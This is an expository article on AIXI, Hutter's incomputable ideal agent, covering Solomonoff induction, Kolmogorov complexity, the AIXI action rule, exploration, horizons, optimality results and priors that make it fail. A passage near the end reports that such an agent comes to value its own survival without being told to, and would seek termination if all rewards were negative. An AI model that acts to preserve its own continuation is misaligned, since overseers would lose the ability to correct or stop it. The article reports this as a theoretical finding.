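# AIXI: an optimal agent that cannot be run, and what it shows about compute and knowledge

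## Agents, programs and the limits of computation

AIXI is a one-line mathematical definition of an ideal intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining decision theory, which picks the best action for someone who knows how likely each outcome is, with a theory of prediction from the 1960s that does not need those probabilities in advance. The definition covers any task whose rules a computer could in principle simulate.

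No computer, however large or fast, can run AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, concede that practical algorithms derived from AIXI do not yet scale. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern combustion engine. A full specification of what an ideal agent would compute has existed for a quarter of a century, but it does not show how to make one. Understanding why requires a few ideas from the theory of computation and the theory of learning.

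### The agent and its environment

Hutter's framework divides the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, along with a numerical reward. The agent can use the whole history of earlier cycles to choose its action, and it aims to maximize the sum of its rewards. Rewards can be scarce. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, so it has to work out which moves led to the result.

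*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) treats the agent and the environment as programs that communicate over two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each program also has a working memory that the other cannot read.

If an agent knows the environment's program, and its possible actions, possible observations and lifetime are all finite, it can find the best course of behaviour by adding up the rewards from every possible one. This search is enormous but finite. If the agent knows only the probabilities of the environment's responses, it maximises expected reward instead. Hutter finds this unremarkable, because assuming a completely known environment removes the difficulty. Unlimited compute alone would not remove it. With enough compute, playing perfect chess is trivial, but driving a car is not, because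 nobody has specified the driving problem exactly. An agent in an unknown environment needs a list of what that environment might be, and Hutter uses computer programs for this list.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

The definition of a program in this theory goes back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936). Alan Turing considered a person calculating on squared paper and broke the work into its simplest steps. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine looks at one square at a time. Its current state and the contents of that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of Turing's examples needs only four states to print 010101 and so on forever.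 Turing argued that for any calculation a person could do by following rules, there is a machine of this kind that can do it.

A machine's table of instructions is a finite string of symbols, and Turing showed how to turn any such table into a whole number. One machine can therefore take the description of another as its input. Turing also wrote out a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine from its tape and produces the same output as that machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, and we would now call the description on the tape a program.

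The halting problem is to find a single procedure that determines, for any program and input, whether the program will halt or run for ever. No such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called H. Then someone could write a program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H answers that it would halt, D runs for ever; if H answers that it would run for ever, D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. Turing proved a closely related result, about whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever, and the textbook version given here came later.

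A quantity can be well defined even though no program can compute it. For each number n, let h(n) be how many programs of at most n bits (binary digits) eventually halt. Each h(n) is a definite whole number. But a program that could calculate h(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. It could run all the programs of at most n bits side by side, wait until h(n) of them had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. So h is incomputable, meaning that no program that always finishes can calculate h(n) for every n.

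### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A program that prints a million zeros needs a loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write, so a few hundred bits are ample. A program that prints the record of a million coin flips can quote the whole record, which makes it a little over a million bits long, and a counting argument shows that a much shorter program almost never exists. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one record in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record itself.

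A disorderly look proves little. The first million binary digits of π would pass for coin flips, yet a short program calculates them.

The figure depends on which universal machine runs the programs, but only up to a constant. A program for one machine will run on another if an interpreter precedes it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the object. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg warns in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that this constant can matter, because the complexities of a particular string on two different machines can differ by any amount.

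Kolmogorov complexity is also incomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a string requires ruling out every shorter program. However long we wait, some of those will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually print the string and stop. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs, but it cannot in general confirm that the latest one is the shortest.

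### Learning by weighing hypotheses

An agent can use the Bayesian method to learn which program it is facing. It gives every hypothesis about the program a starting weight, called its prior probability. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible next observation. After the next observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what was observed, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. The agent's own forecast, called a Bayesian mixture, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts.

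Suppose a learner has three hypotheses about a string of bits, each with a starting weight of one third: "always 0", "0 and 1 in alternation" and "a fair coin". The first bit is 0, which has probability 1 under the first two hypotheses and one half under the third, so the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second bit is also 0. The weight of "alternation" drops to 0, "always 0" rises to 0.8 and the coin stays at 0.2, so the learner now expects another 0 with probability 0.9. After ten zeros, "always 0" has more than 99.9 per cent of the weight.

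If the true hypothesis is on the list with some positive weight, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The learner's losses on the way are also limited. Each forecast's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so better forecasts have lower scores. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total score exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is the hypothesis's starting weight, however long the data run. For a hypothesis that started at 1/1024, the limit is ten bits. The limit holds because the mixture is a sum that includes w times the probability the hypothesis assigned to the data, so the mixture's probability for the data is never lower than that term.

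This holds only for hypotheses on the list. If the string is 001001001, the third bit rules out "always 0", and from then on the learner treats a regular sequence as coin flips.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff's remedy was to put every program on the list. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set prior probabilities by the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce the data. The modern form is easiest to grasp as an experiment, which Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe. Feed a universal machine an endless series of fair coin tosses as its program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with a given string x. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so

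M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x,

where p stops at the last bit the machine needs to read before x is complete. This M is the universal prior, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. To predict, divide: the probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x).

Writers on the subject often trace the construction of M to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. M keeps every program that fits the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One can also write the prior explicitly as a Bayesian mixture in which each distribution has weight 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that this version agrees with M up to a constant factor.

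Such a prior covers every computable regularity because each one can be generated by a program, and every program has some weight. If a 500-bit program generates the sequence, M gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−500) however long the sequence runs, so the total loss never exceeds 500 bits. A forecast that gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit of loss, so M can make at most 500 such forecasts in an infinite sequence.

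The guarantee extends to sequences that involve chance. If a computable probability distribution produces the data, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff's forecasts have a finite sum over all time, roughly proportional to the complexity of that distribution. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The forecasts approach certainty on the even bits and a probability of one half on the odd bits, even though no one tells the predictor that π is involved. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

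M is incomputable, though, since the sum depends on which programs ever get as far as printing x. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument in 1963, restated by Sterkenburg, that no cleverer design can avoid this. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at every step and then choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better than chance on it. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must therefore be incomputable.

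Limiting the theory to computable regularities is still an assumption about the world. The statistician Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature may not be subject to the limits that bind statisticians, and Solomonoff's theorem sets no bound on the errors when the source is incomputable. Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory vindicates Occam's razor, because the proof of convergence needs only that every hypothesis has positive weight, and the same family of priors can be defined without mentioning short descriptions. That seems right about convergence in the long run, but the weights do affect the guarantee on losses along the way, which is tighter for hypotheses that start with more weight.

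A predictor built for the data in hand can do better than a universal one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) bounds this advantage for a version of Solomonoff induction that can also use a store of background information. A competing predictor's advantage cannot exceed the information about the data that it already contained.

### From Solomonoff to AIXI

Solomonoff studied physics in Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and in 1956 he attended the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. There he proposed the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its start, which did not fit the other participants' schemes. He published a first report on his solution in November 1960 and the full theory in two journal papers in 1964. Complexity was only a by-product for him. The Russian mathematician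 Andrei Kolmogorov developed the same idea of complexity independently. Few people read Solomonoff until Kolmogorov began to cite him in 1968, which helps to explain why the idea is called Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the universal prior mathematically rigorous around 1970.

Solomonoff's predictor makes predictions without acting on its environment. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, released in April 2000, Hutter extended the universal prior to an agent whose actions change what it will see next. He replaced the true environment probabilities that decision theory requires with the universal mixture, which he wrote as ξ (xi), so the agent was first named AIξ. In the abstract, Hutter already describes the agent's incomputability as its "major drawback".

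The book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), a 500-page textbook for students, came out in May 2024. It explains the background that the earlier book left out, adds two decades of later results, and includes algorithms for approximating AIXI that readers can program themselves.

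## How AIXI chooses an action

The rule by which AIXI picks its next action fits on one line. Call an observation together with its reward a percept. In cycle k the agent has already taken k − 1 actions and received as many percepts, and its last cycle will be number m. Hutter defines the next action as

aₖ = arg max (over aₖ) Σ (over oₖrₖ) … max (over aₘ) Σ (over oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ (over q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

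where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. U is the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The instruction "arg max" picks the action for which everything to its right comes out largest.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, divide the line into learning, which is the sum over programs, and planning, which is the alternating maxima and sums. The line is easiest to follow from the inside out, starting with the programs.

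### From programs to a plan

Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. Given a series of actions, it prints a series of percepts. The first k − 1 actions and percepts in the condition are the agent's real history, and the rest are one possible future. A program counts towards that future only if it reproduces every past percept and then prints that future's percepts. A program that gets even one past percept wrong is permanently excluded, and all of AIXI's learning consists of this elimination. The agent keeps its whole history and checks the programs against it again in every cycle.

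Each program q that is consistent with the agent's history so far gets weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. This is the weighting in Solomonoff's universal prior, except that the programs also read the agent's actions as input. Hutter omits the usual Bayesian rescaling because dividing every action's value by the same number does not change which action has the highest value.

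A program of this kind always returns the same percepts for the same actions, but an environment that involves chance is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. If a slot machine pays out on the toss of a coin, the candidates include a program for each possible run of tosses, with the tosses written into it. Each toss adds one bit to the program and so halves its weight, just as a probability of one half would. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent equation that sums over probability distributions, using Solomonoff's weights of 2^(−K). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has the shortest definition, in which AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

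AIXI then adds up the rewards that each possible future would bring, from the present cycle to the last, and multiplies the sum by the total weight of the programs that predict that future. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them.

AIXI then plans backwards from the last cycle of its life, m. For each history that could lead to cycle m, it averages the reward for each possible action over the percepts that might follow, and picks the action with the highest average. Next, it finds the best actions for cycle m − 1 in the same way, and so on back to the present. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, and repeats the whole calculation when the real percept arrives.

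A chess program searches a similar tree of moves and replies, but at the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. AIXI instead takes a weighted average over the replies, a procedure called expectimax. Hutter points out that assuming the worst reply is optimal only if the opponent plays rationally, and that a player who has discovered an opponent's mistakes can do better by exploiting them.

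### An example with two programs

Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history and that it has two actions, Left and Right. Program A is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 0.6 for Left and 0 for Right. Program B is 4 bits long and gives a reward of 0.6 for Left and 1 for Right. In reality, infinitely many programs would fit the history, and they would be much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights are 1/8 and 1/16, which rescale to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

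With one cycle left, Left is worth 0.6 and Right is worth 1/3, so the agent goes Left.

With more cycles left, the agent also has to consider what it would learn. Going Left teaches it nothing, because both programs predict 0.6. Going Right settles the matter, since a reward of 1 eliminates A and a reward of 0 eliminates B. If B turns out to be true, the agent keeps going Right and collects m in total. If A is true, it has wasted one cycle and collects 0.6 in each of the others. The two plans are therefore worth

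Right first: (1/3) × m + (2/3) × 0.6(m − 1) = m/3 + 0.4(m − 1)

Left always: 0.6m

| Cycles left (m) | Left always | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 72.93 |

The plans tie at m = 3, and trying Right is better from m = 4 onward. The trial lowers expected reward by about 0.27 in the first cycle and raises it by about 0.13 in each later one, so it takes two later cycles to make up the loss and a third to come out ahead. Delaying the trial by a cycle would lose one of those gains, so if the trial is worth making at all, the agent should make it at once. Hutter suggests breaking the tie by taking the alphabetically first option, which here is Left.

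An agent that knew from the start which program was true would expect m/3 + 0.4m. AIXI's plan has an expected reward 0.4 lower, however long the agent lives, because it gives up 0.6 in the first cycle if A is true, and A is true with probability 2/3. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of agents that plan with explicit uncertainty, notes that the best policy for an agent that does not know its environment generally earns less than the best policy for one that does, because the agent may have to use some of its actions to learn about the environment.

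### Exploration without a bonus for curiosity

At m = 4, the agent chooses Right first because of the order of the maxima and averages in the equation. Each later maximum comes after an average over the percepts that precede it, so an action gets credit for the better choices that its result will make possible. The equation has no separate reward for curiosity. If the agent had to commit to all its actions in advance, Right would give an average reward of 1/3 per cycle and Left 0.6, so the best list of any length would be Left throughout. Trying Right is better only because the agent chooses its second action after seeing the first reward.

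Designers of practical learning systems often add an incentive to explore, such as occasional random actions or a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Such bonuses can favour the wrong experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. If it chooses inspection, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. If it chooses play, it never gets that answer, but the display keeps producing random digits and colours according to rules the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so play provides more variety than inspection but no additional information.

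Viteri and colleagues worked out the exact best policies under several standard bonuses, so poor training cannot explain the result. With a bonus for rarely seen observations, every best policy skips inspection once the reward covers 64 steps or more. Bonuses for surprising observations and for influence over what the agent will observe next also lead it to skip inspection. A bonus for the total information gained about which world is the real one, added up without discounting, does better if the list of possible worlds is finite.

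AIXI would not prefer the display, because random digits that bring no reward add nothing to the value of a plan. But it might not inspect either. If none of its rewards depended on whether the alarm would ring, knowing the answer would add nothing, and the two modes would have equal value. AIXI seeks information only when it expects that information to increase its reward. Viteri and colleagues rank policies by the evidence they collect, and an agent that maximises reward has no reason to rank highly.

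Trained networks can also explore without a bonus. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to estimate the value of actions, with reward as its only objective. In one task it chose repeatedly among three options with unknown chances of giving a reward, which changed about every 30 rounds on average. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, scored 0.61. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the chances changed after one round on average, since learning them was then of little use. It fell to −0.05 when the model's input was limited to the last 32 tokens of its history.

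These two results fit the two-program example, in which trying Right is worthwhile only if the environment lasts and the agent remembers what happened. A third result fits less well. When Rentschler and Roberts retrained the model to value only the current round, it kept exploring, whereas an exact planner that looks one cycle ahead would go Left. They suggest that the model's estimates varied with the details of its history, which made its choices vary too, much as in Thompson sampling. In a second task, finding a path across a grid with holes, looking beyond the current attempt did raise the score, from 0.41 to 0.67. The model had also learned from records of random play, so random actions had already provided the exploration during training. The experiments show that exploration can come from maximising reward, but some of it may not have come from planning.

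Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment, but it can also stop earlier. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives the example of an agent that values each cycle's reward 0.9 times as much as the previous cycle's. This agent must explore early in its life. If it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that another try will be rewarded is too small to justify the reward it would have to give up. It then stops trying the action, so if its estimate is wrong, it will not find out.

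### The horizon

Whether the agent in the example explores depends on m. So far m has been the end of the agent's life. Veness and colleagues instead use a window that moves with the agent, so that it always looks the same number of cycles ahead. With a window of two cycles, the agent would go Left forever, because the same calculation would give the same answer in every cycle. It would predict its own rewards perfectly, but if B were the true program, it would still lose 0.4 in every cycle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that an agent of this kind learns to predict the parts of the environment it sees but may never learn about more rewarding parts it does not visit.

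A horizon of one cycle is enough for some tasks. An agent that guesses the next bit of a sequence cannot affect later bits, so it loses nothing by maximising only its next reward. Hutter observes that an agent with this horizon would play chess very badly, even if it were rewarded after every move for the pieces on the board.

Hutter considers several ways to set the horizon, and each has a drawback. If the agent's lifetime is known, m should equal it, but usually it isn't. Another option is to discount, multiplying each successive cycle's reward by another factor of some number γ below 1, as if the agent had a probability γ of surviving each cycle. This introduces a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which someone still has to choose. In the two-program example, the two plans tie when γ is 2/3, which corresponds to three cycles. A third option lets the horizon grow with the agent's age.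 Hutter remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived, but is uncomfortable with building in such a limit from the start. Hutter prefers a discount of 2^(−K(k)) for cycle k, where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. This makes the agent's effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

An infinite horizon would remove the need to choose a length, but it can make an agent act very badly. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, with a reward of 1 for each day off and 0 for each day of work. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn only about 73. An agent with a longer life should work longer before resting. If its life is infinite, it can always improve its plan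 by working one more day, so it never takes a holiday and its total reward is zero. An agent that knew the rules perfectly would make the same mistake, so the infinite horizon causes the failure, not AIXI's way of learning.

Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought that any number that is large and simple enough, such as 2^(2^16), might do, or that the horizon might turn out to be a central problem for planning in general. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still list a horizon or discounting scheme among the things that someone must specify. They write that for tasks without an end, there is no uniquely best way to weigh near rewards against distant ones.

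### What the equation contains and what it lacks

The equation contains no vision, language, stored facts about the world or rules of logic. In 2012, Hutter described all of AIXI's inference as tentative, with deduction as a limiting case for probabilities very close to 0 or 1. He called it an interesting open problem to show that AIXI would learn to reason logically when this helped it collect reward.

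To show how much such an agent would have to learn, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its observations come from a camera and a microphone, its actions control motors and a loudspeaker, and its reward combines the state of its battery and body with signals from a teacher. The robot would have to learn to see, speak and move from scratch, and it would run out of battery without a teacher to guide it at first.

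The equation needs no built-in knowledge because its sum already includes programs that simulate a room seen through a camera or a teacher who speaks English. AIXI has to identify those programs from its percepts.

Hutter lists what someone must still supply: a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, a reference machine U and a lifetime m. Once these are fixed, the equation determines every action, apart from ties. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI "nearly parameter-free" in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The reference machine sets the length of every program and so affects how much the agent explores. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), some choices of reference machine can stop the agent from exploring at all.

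AIXI also needs a reward channel, which delivers the reward as a number inside each percept. The equation does not specify what that number should measure, which causes its own problems. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a function that assigns a value to the agent's whole history, so that a designer can specify other goals.

This change exposes an assumption in the original equation. Some programs print percepts for a while and then stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. The usual version of AIXI assigns no further reward once a program stops printing, as though the agent had died. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but the risky one has an even chance of ending the interaction. If each cycle's reward counts half as much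 as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 on their scale and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. The agent therefore values its survival in this example, although nobody has told it to. If every possible reward were negative, the same equation would lead the agent to seek its own death, because receiving no further reward would be the best outcome available.

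## In what sense AIXI is optimal

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the reward is averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. It is true by construction, because AIXI's equation picks the actions that maximise this average. An agent designed for one environment can still beat AIXI there, since an average implies little about any single environment.

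The best action on average can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, yes is clearly the better answer, but the man will shoot anyone who gives it in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet on the evidence. AIXI is optimal in the same sense, except that its choices also depend on its prior. Theorists have therefore looked for guarantees that hold in each environment separately.

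### Guarantees for each environment

In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The earlier example with two programs shows what the condition demands. With four cycles left, three possible plans have these expected rewards:

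| Plan | If A is true | If B is true | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first, then the better action | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.53 |
| Left always | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.40 |
| Right always | 0 | 4.0 | 1.33 |

"Right always" is not Pareto optimal here, because "Right first" does better under A and equally well under B. Neither "Right first" nor "Left always" beats the other under both programs.

AIXI is Pareto optimal because a policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, whose average is already the highest. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement and adds a balanced version, in which no policy's weighted gains over AIXI exceed its weighted losses. For example, switching from "Right first" to "Left always" gains 0.6 if A is true and loses 1.6 if B is true. After weighting by 2/3 and 1/3, the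 gain is 0.40 and the loss is 0.53.

A more ambitious goal is to do nearly as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter calls an agent self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every one of them, its average reward per cycle approaches that of the informed agent as the lifetime m grows. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are the environments in that class.

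The argument compares shortfalls, meaning the expected reward that an agent misses because it did not know the environment. Since the Bayesian agent maximises weighted reward, its weighted total shortfall cannot exceed that of the policy known to succeed. Its shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's weight w, is only one part of its total. So

Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment ≤ (1/w) × successful policy's weighted total shortfall.

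Per cycle, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as m grows, and so the left-hand side must as well.

Hutter's example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy keeps returning to every state, so no mistake is permanent. A crude policy succeeds in all of them. In a lifetime of m cycles, it acts at random for about m^(2/3) cycles, estimates from the results what each action leads to, and then does whatever is best according to the estimate. If m is a million, about ten thousand cycles are random, or 1 per cent. By Hutter's theorem the Bayesian agent succeeds too, unless it discounts future rewards by a fixed factor γ, because its horizon then never lengthens.

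AIXI's own list is far larger and includes environments in which a mistake can be permanent. Suppose that in one environment going Left in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and going Right brings 0 for ever. In a second environment the rewards are reversed. The agent must choose before it has any evidence, so no policy can do well in both. No policy is therefore self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, and the theorem does not apply to that class.

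Asymptotic optimality penalizes permanent mistakes less, because it compares the agent at each cycle with the best that any agent could do from the same position. An agent that took the wrong first action gets a reward of 0 for ever, but it has no shortfall because any other agent in its position would also get 0. In the weak version, the agent may even keep making occasional mistakes, provided that its average shortfall over all the cycles so far approaches zero.

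AIXI does not meet even the weak standard in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They trace the problem to discounting, which makes the agent start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. It may then permanently abandon a better action, as the agent that discounts by 0.9 does in the earlier example.

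### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's objective into a measure of intelligence for any agent. An agent with policy π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ (over μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where μ runs over the computable environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. They include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which makes the sum finite without a discount rate.

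The ranking of simple agents looks sensible. An agent that acts at random scores low because it does not exploit even simple regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since it does well only in one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter place both below a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. It takes that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner fails on a very simple task that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one. A learner that also records its last two actions solves the task and so scores higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how high a human would score, because the brain is specialised for human senses.

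AIXI has the highest possible score. The score is the weighted sum of a policy's expected rewards in the separate environments, which equals its expected reward in the universal mixture. AIXI maximises expected reward in the mixture, so it also maximises the score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore evidence of its intelligence only to the extent that there are other reasons to think the score measures intelligence.

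The score's weight 2^(−K(μ)) is disputed. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, and point out that intelligence tests also reward choosing the simplest pattern. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, so the weights would need another justification.

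The score is incomputable, and so is the agent that attains its maximum. With discounting, however, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table. Rewards after some cycle k add little to the score, so a program that stores AIXI's actions for every possible history up to cycle k and acts arbitrarily after that scores almost as well as AIXI. The table is finite, so such a program exists. The proof provides no way to fill in the table without already knowing what AIXI would do.

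### Priors that make AIXI fail

For prediction, the choice of reference machine changes the bound on total error by only a constant. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that no similar guarantee holds when an agent must also choose actions. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, however foolish.

Let π be any computable policy and ξ be AIXI's usual mixture, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. We can define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward becomes 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. A new mixture can give the hell environment a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005. This mixture is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight and some universal machine generates the mixture.

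After rescaling, the hell environment has about 99 per cent of the weight and ξ about 1 per cent. If the agent departs from π, it gets a reward of 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. The agent therefore follows π as long as the expected reward from doing so is more than 0.01.

Experience cannot correct this, because while the agent follows π, both environments give the same probabilities to everything it sees, so their relative weights never change. The agent could tell them apart only by departing from π, and it does not risk that. It may keep playing a slot machine that pays a little forever, even though the one beside it pays much more. In a task that rewards correct prediction of random-looking bits, it can end up predicting only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing. It departs from π only if its expected reward from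 π falls below the threshold, when it has little left to lose. A very short horizon also protects it in prediction tasks, because an agent that considers only the next reward ignores the threat.

The same change would hardly matter to a predictor. The old mixture keeps a weight of 0.005 in the new one, so by the bound on Bayesian losses, switching to the new mixture would add less than eight bits to the predictor's total loss, however long the data ran. The difference arises because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecasts, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

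Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Its reference machine reads m extra bits at the start of every program and uses them to flip the agent's actions, with a 1 swapping Left and Right in the corresponding cycle. Every pattern of flips has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the underlying program receives an even mixture of all possible action sequences. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

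These results undermine the Legg–Hutter score as an objective measure. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses an ordinary reference machine. An ordinary AIXI can also score near the minimum if the score's reference machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes the agent forever for taking AIXI's first action and rewards it for taking any other. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives almost the highest possible score.

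Pareto optimality, Hutter's minimum requirement, does not depend on the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that it excludes no policy when the class contains all computable environments. "Right first" beat "Right always" when only programs A and B were possible. The larger class also contains a program that gives no reward in the first cycle and then checks the second action. If that action is Right, the program gives a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on; if it is Left, it gives 0. "Right first" switches to Left after getting no reward in the first cycle and so gets nothing, while "Right always" gets 1 in each of the last three cycles. "Right first" therefore no longer does at least as well everywhere. The general proof shows that for any policy and any rival, there is an environment of this kind that checks the action at a point where the two choose differently.

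Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine, though they allow it may still serve as a gold standard. A decade later, Wyeth and Hutter write that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are still difficult to prove for universal agents.

### Possible repairs

One response is to give the agent more data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies a predictor that spreads its initial weight over all universal machines and updates those weights on a dataset of separate sequences. After the update, its combined forecast still matches the universal prior of a single machine, so learning from the dataset has the same effect as switching to a reference machine better suited to the data.

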